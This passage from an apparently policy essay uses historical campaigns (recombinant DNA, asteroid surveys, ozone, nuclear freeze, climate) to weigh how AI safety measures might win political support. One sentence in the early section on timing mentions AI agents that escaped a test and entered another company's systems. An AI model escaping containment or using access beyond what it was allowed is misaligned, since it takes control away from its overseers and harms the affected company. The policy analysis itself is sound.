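Some lawmakers already react this way. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the lawmaker also admitted that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported the select committee. The alarm may have reduced the lawmaker's trust in Coxon while still helping to bring about a practical step.

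Computer security, Hanson's own example of a subject without fans, also shows the drawback of staying quiet. Security experts, he said, warn companies cautiously and are roughly right. Companies believe them but attend to more immediate business and remain insecure. A government with wars and budgets to deal with might likewise believe 100 trusted AI experts and still not act. If CeSIA is right that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, many of them don't yet know there is a risk to consider.

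The choice also depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and anyone who agrees has good reason not to use up the public's patience now. Someone who expects it within a few years has little reason to protect their credibility for 2040. Worried experts can now also cite events that have already happened. If an expert tells an official that agents escaped from a test and entered another company's systems, the official can check the story, and the expert won't lose credibility if no disaster has happened by 2030.

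### Whether AI risk becomes a party issue

Americans have not yet split by party over AI risk as they did over climate change. Most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and neither party is clearly more trusted on the subject. The kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act each have sponsors from both parties, and Republican leaders in the Senate have helped negotiate a separate safety bill.

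The cues since September have been less balanced. Schumer accused the Trump administration of "looking the other way," while Trump and Johnson presented caution as a way to lose to China. Hickenlooper told Democrats in a letter that they had a two-year "audition" before the next presidential election, with AI safety as one of their three priorities. He added that a select committee would help make them the party Americans trust. Such an appeal is a normal way to persuade colleagues to take up a cause, but it also gives Republicans a reason to oppose that cause.

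Zaller's model suggests that a split would appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely, because they would hear their leaders' objections and become less worried. Republicans who pay little attention would hardly change. A pollster could look for this shift by comparing Republicans according to how much political news they follow. The national average might hide this shift for a while, because Democrats could become more worried at the same time.

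Agreement among company heads may not prevent the split. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace in September, but most voters look to their party rather than to technology executives. Zaller also came to think that interest groups and activists shape what a party stands for more than scientifically minded experts do. Each party's position on AI may therefore depend on whether investors, unions, parents' groups or national-security officials have the most influence within it.

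A partisan split would do more damage to a safety law than to research or voluntary agreements. To pass one, Democrats need at least four Republican senators, and a Republican who supports an unpopular bill has to explain that support to the party's primary voters. Those voters may not have cared about AI before, but if their leaders call the bill a gift to China, some will be ready to hold it against a senator who supported it.

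The first recorded votes on AI safety could strongly affect public concern. In the climate study, Republican votes against environmental bills were one of the two strongest influences on it. If Democrats bring up a safety bill in January that nearly every Republican opposes, they will show worried voters whom to blame and Republican voters which side their party is on. Sponsors could wait until they have a few Republican votes, as the senators negotiating with John Thune and Ted Cruz have tried to. Waiting makes a lasting law more likely, but it is hard to recommend to anyone who believes Coxon's timetable.

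## How earlier technical risks won support

Scientists asked people to act on uncertain dangers long before AI. In 1974, biologists paused some genetic engineering, and two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Astronomers later asked for a search for dangerous asteroids. All three groups were small at first, but they got most of what they wanted. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change got much less of what they wanted, despite having far larger followings.

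### Biologists agree to stop

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards, and *Science* published it on July 26. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

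According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request to pause research covered only experiments with animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The pause was short because scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that let research resume. The National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists at the meeting, while Time counts 134. A new federal committee then began work on guidelines for laboratories.

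Neither Congress nor the public had to approve the pause. Many of the biologists who gave up experiments understood the danger, and they lost only about seven months. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial ambitions in the field even then, but no company was yet selling a product that the pause would have taken off the market. It would also have been hard to benefit from cheating, because scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and colleagues would have noticed.

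### A search for asteroids

An asteroid a kilometer wide could cause destruction worldwide if it hit the Earth. In the early 1990s astronomers were finding the large ones so slowly that a nearly complete census would have taken several centuries. Congress asked NASA how to speed this up, and NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (January 1992) proposed a network of telescopes that could finish in about 25 years. The NASA scientist David Morrison presented the plan to a House committee in 1993. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), he recalled "very little recognition or support outside this committee" at the time.

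In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. That same week, as Morrison recalled in an exchange published by SpaceRef, Congress asked NASA for a way to finish the asteroid census in ten years. NASA asked a committee to plan this, then effectively rejected its recommendations. In 1998 Congress finally directed NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometer wide within a decade. NASA finished a little late, and The Jerusalem Post reports that its survey accounted for 93% of the about 1,000 asteroids of that size.

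The search had no organized opponents, since nobody profits from undiscovered asteroids. It was also cheap. ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects* puts American spending at $4 million a year, or a little over a cent per person. Yet the formal goal came six years after the proposal, and only after a comet had hit another planet. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal, to find 90% of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but it provided no new money. A National Research Council committee concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline.

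### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and a 1971 estimate had linked each 1% of lost ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

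At that point, banning CFCs looked expensive. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative." A company spokesman said that CFC-related industries added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. But consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and the government banned most remaining CFC sprays in 1978.

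Progress then stopped for several years. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration was wary of new rules. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. More than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFCs by about the end of the century. By 1990 they had agreed to phase them out. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals have since fallen by more than 95%.

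Sunstein, a law professor, argues that the United States led because the treaty was an exceptionally good deal for Americans. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the treaty | 21 | 3,575 | $170 |
| Only the US follows it | 21 | 1,373 | $65 |

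The benefits came mainly from preventing about five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, an estimate that depends on predictions spanning nearly two centuries. Even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have gained the United States more than $6 for each dollar spent. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action.

### Haas's epistemic communities

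The political scientist Peter Haas thought experts deserved much of the credit. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common, illustrated here with ozone:

- They share values that give them a reason to act, such as preventing cancer.
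- They agree about cause and effect, for example that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.
- They judge evidence by the same standards, such as which measurements and models to trust.
- They want the same kind of policy, in this case lower CFC emissions.

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask experts to interpret the problem. The experts' answer then shapes what the officials want. Some experts also get posts in government or international bodies, which lets them keep their influence after the first decision.

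Such a community can be very small. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network Haas identified, lists at least 11 people, including Rowland and Molina, the NASA scientist Robert Watson, and Richard Benedick, a State Department official. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), these people affected the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont.

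DuPont's own history partly supports this. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), two of the company's scientists studied the problem in 1986 with models similar to those in an international assessment, and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to support a limit. One of the scientists, Mack McFarland, later sat on the international panel that found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of the panel's report in March 1988, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

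Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, objects that the community Haas describes hardly existed when the important early decisions were made. In the early 1980s, six reports gave differing accounts of the science, and Watson did not get researchers to write a joint report until 1986. Before that, a few outspoken scientists had called for a ban on CFC sprays, while many colleagues considered Rowland an extremist. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, quotes a description of CFCs in 1978, the year the United States banned the sprays, as a potentially serious but "as yet unconfirmed" danger.

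Europe is a better test of whether the experts' diagnosis was enough to bring about controls on CFCs. British and French officials could read the same papers as American officials, so if the diagnosis had been enough, all three governments should have acted at about the same time. But Britain and France resisted controls for years, and Britain's position closely followed that of Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC producer.

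Public alarm may explain part of the difference. Grundmann counts eight *New York Times* articles on ozone in the weeks before Montreal and two in the German press. American environmentalists also campaigned in Britain, so effectively that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. But Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites an American poll from the winter after Montreal in which fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about ozone. It ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water.

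These accounts fit together if the public mattered most in the 1970s. Shoppers who changed their deodorant did lasting damage to the CFC business. American producers had too much capacity, couldn't raise prices, and lost an estimated 20% of the world market to foreign competitors. DuPont therefore had less to defend by 1986. It had also identified possible replacements, which it expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the older CFCs. Few customers would pay that while CFCs were legal, but worldwide restrictions could make the business profitable. The higher price would add little to the cost of a refrigerator, because the gas was a small part of that cost.

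DuPont officials wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, and supported the treaty partly because they feared stricter American rules. They told Maxwell and Briscoe that expiring patents had no influence on the company's change of policy, though some observers have claimed that the patents explained it. The experts Haas describes told governments and DuPont which chemicals to cut and by how much. Europe's resistance suggests that these experts could not have persuaded governments to make the cuts without the consumers and the substitutes.

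### Majority support for a nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put to a vote, and it spread quickly. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it in March 1982. On June 12 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, though Hewitt and Lawson put the crowd at 750,000. Either figure is less than half a percent of the US population, far below Chenoweth's 3.5% threshold.

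Voters in ten states considered the freeze that autumn, and those in nine approved it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *New York City, 1982* reports 10.7 million votes in favor out of about 18 million, or 60%. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found average support of about 72%, with 20% opposed.

Congress was less enthusiastic. In August 1982 the House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. It approved a resolution the following May by 278 to 149, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* notes that it was not binding. Reagan's supporters had also added a condition that would cancel any freeze if arms reductions did not follow in time. Only 34 senators supported the proposal, according to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, and the Senate defeated it. Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won the election, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated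 one.

Unlike the biologists, the campaigners could not carry out their own proposal. They had to persuade a president who wanted more weapons, and then the Soviet government had to agree. Reagan's officials considered the freeze a threat to their whole defense program and formed a group from several departments to campaign against it around the country.

Wittner argues that the movement succeeded anyway, by changing Reagan's mind. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the autumn of 1983, as protests spread, he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The remark is good evidence for Wittner's argument because Reagan made it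 privately and gave political pressure as his reason.

It is harder to credit the movement with the agreements that followed. They came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the freeze campaign was already fading. Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners often and said their ideas had influenced him, but he also led a country with a failing economy and its own reasons to spend less on weapons. The protests probably made Reagan readier to negotiate, but that might not have led to agreements without a Soviet leader who also wanted to negotiate.

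### Agreement about the climate, slow action

Climate scientists reached broad agreement early. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988 to assess the research, gave the same likely range in its fifth report in 2013. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Social Sciences & the Alternative Energy Future* describes climate science as far more certain than ozone science was in 1989.

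Governments signed a general convention on climate change in 1992. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Later that year in Kyoto, industrial countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels by about 2010, but the United States never ratified the treaty. In Paris in 2015, countries agreed on a limit for warming but let each government choose its own cuts.

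Sunstein attributes the contrast with ozone to costs and benefits. Influential studies in the 1990s suggested that the Kyoto treaty would cost Americans much more than it gained them, even if every other country complied. Those studies may have been wrong, and some economists thought they understated the benefits. But senators of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad deal, and that belief decided their votes.

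Grundmann put more of the blame on the scientists' strategy, arguing that the IPCC kept researchers to cautious joint statements and so left newspapers and television to the skeptics. American concern was modest. The share who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 35% in 1991, 24% in 1997, the year of the Kyoto meeting, and 33% in 2001. But press attention alone did not help much. By Grundmann's count, American news outlets ran 1,640 stories around the Kyoto meeting, ten times as many as around the Berlin meeting two years before. Politicians may have affected public concern more than bolder statements from scientists could have, as the studies of elite cues would suggest.

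In 2002 Grundmann also doubted that climate policy was slow because the problem was bigger than ozone depletion, noting that Europe was making progress. But in the same paper Grundmann attributed Britain's and Germany's emissions cuts largely to luck, because Britain had closed coal mines and East Germany's economy had collapsed. In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), Grundmann accepts that the climate challenge is several orders of magnitude larger. Five companies in four countries had dominated CFC production, while almost every business and household burns fossil fuels or buys from someone who does.

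### Testing the obvious rule

The five cases suggest that a few experts are enough when action requires little sacrifice and hardly anyone objects. They provide weaker evidence that wide support is needed when action requires major sacrifice.

| Case | Who would pay | Worth doing without other governments? | Public support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, for about seven months | Yes | Not needed | Pause, then safety guidelines |
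| Asteroids | Taxpayers, about $4 million a year | Yes | Not needed | 93% of the largest found |
| Ozone | Chemical companies and their customers | Yes, by EPA estimates | Strong among shoppers in the 1970s | CFCs nearly eliminated |
| Nuclear freeze | Weapons programs in both countries | No, because the proposal was mutual | About 72% in polls | No freeze, but later arms cuts |
| Climate change | Most of the economy | No, by the estimates senators believed | 24 to 40% very worried, 1991 to 2001 | Weak agreements and slow cuts |

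Asteroid searches show that a low price and a lack of opponents may not be enough to win support. NASA could find $4 million a year for the first search, but Congress did not fund the harder one, although no lobby opposed it.

The ozone case fits the rule less well, because action became cheap only after people had begun to act. In 1975 the industry predicted huge losses. Consumers and the spray ban then made CFCs less profitable, and the threat of more rules gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared this to the chicken and the egg, because there would be no substitutes without regulation, yet many people thought regulation was impossible until substitutes were promised. Someone applying the rule in 1975 would have classed ozone as costly and predicted failure.

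None of the five cases shows wide support winning a costly measure. The freeze had the widest support and did not pass. A possible success outside these cases is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which followed the Big Ask campaign. That one example makes it plausible that wide support can help pass costly laws, but it is little evidence of how much support is needed.

The need for cooperation could also explain the results in the table. In all three successes, the people who acted expected to gain even if foreign governments did nothing, while in the other two cases they needed a rival's cooperation. This explanation fits the results as well as cost does, so these cases can't show which matters more.

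With so few cases, some explanation will nearly always fit. There are ten ways to choose three cases out of five. If a yes-or-no feature applies to three cases at random, it therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of picking out exactly the three successes. Suppose a historian considers ten unrelated features of this kind, such as whether the danger could be photographed or whether a single company led the industry. The chance that at least one fits perfectly is

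1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

These five cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Historians write less about warnings that nobody heeded, and hardly at all about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. A proper test would start from a list of every technical warning in some period, including the forgotten ones, and record the cost people expected before they knew the result. Without such a test, the histories are most useful for showing how things can go wrong, since one clear counterexample can prove that neither expert agreement nor a large majority guarantees action.

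### Where AI fits

AI risk already has about a hundred times as many specialists as the ozone chart has names. But AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they still disagree about cause and effect. Their disagreement need not prevent action, since the United States banned most CFC sprays before the danger was confirmed. But it makes it easier for officials to choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear.

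Public opinion on AI looks more like opinion on the nuclear freeze, since polls show large majorities in favor of safety rules. But the freeze campaign could fill Central Park, while marches about AI risk have drawn a few hundred people at most.

The cost to companies depends on the measure. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, as the California and New York laws require, costs a large company little. A ban on superintelligence would end projects in which companies have invested enormous sums. CFC sales were about $1 billion a year at their peak. By one count, local opposition stalled $156 billion of data center construction in 2025. These figures come from different decades and compare construction with yearly sales, but neither difference is large enough to explain the gap.

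CFC producers were also diversified chemical companies with other products to sell, whereas many large businesses get nearly all their revenue from fossil fuels, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019). OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to oil companies than to DuPont in this respect, since AI is their whole business. Google could more easily survive a limit on its most capable models. The industry's election spending also suggests determined opposition, although Anthropic has supported the other side.

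Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from a rule and forming coalitions of "the green and the greedy." An AI company unusually good at proving its models safe might want a law requiring such proof from everyone. The company heads who endorsed a slower pace in September could also slow down more easily if their competitors had to do the same. But DuPont had a replacement to sell, and its old product was barely profitable. Nobody yet sells a system that is known to be safe and does everything the most advanced AI could do.

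A ban on superintelligence is the AI proposal most like the nuclear freeze, because both raise fears of losing ground to a rival country. Speaker Johnson has warned about losing the race to China, and Forsberg's opponents said a freeze would leave America open to Soviet blackmail. An American ban would not protect Americans from a system built in another country. Testing is different, because a company that finds a dangerous fault in its own model makes everyone safer whatever China does.

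Ozone policy did not need every country at the start. The American spray ban gave European producers an advantage, and American companies complained. Grundmann suggests this helped turn these companies into supporters of an international treaty, since they wanted their competitors to face the same limits. AI companies under strict American rules might likewise press for a treaty that covers Chinese developers. They might also press Congress to repeal the rules, which would be quicker and not need China's agreement.
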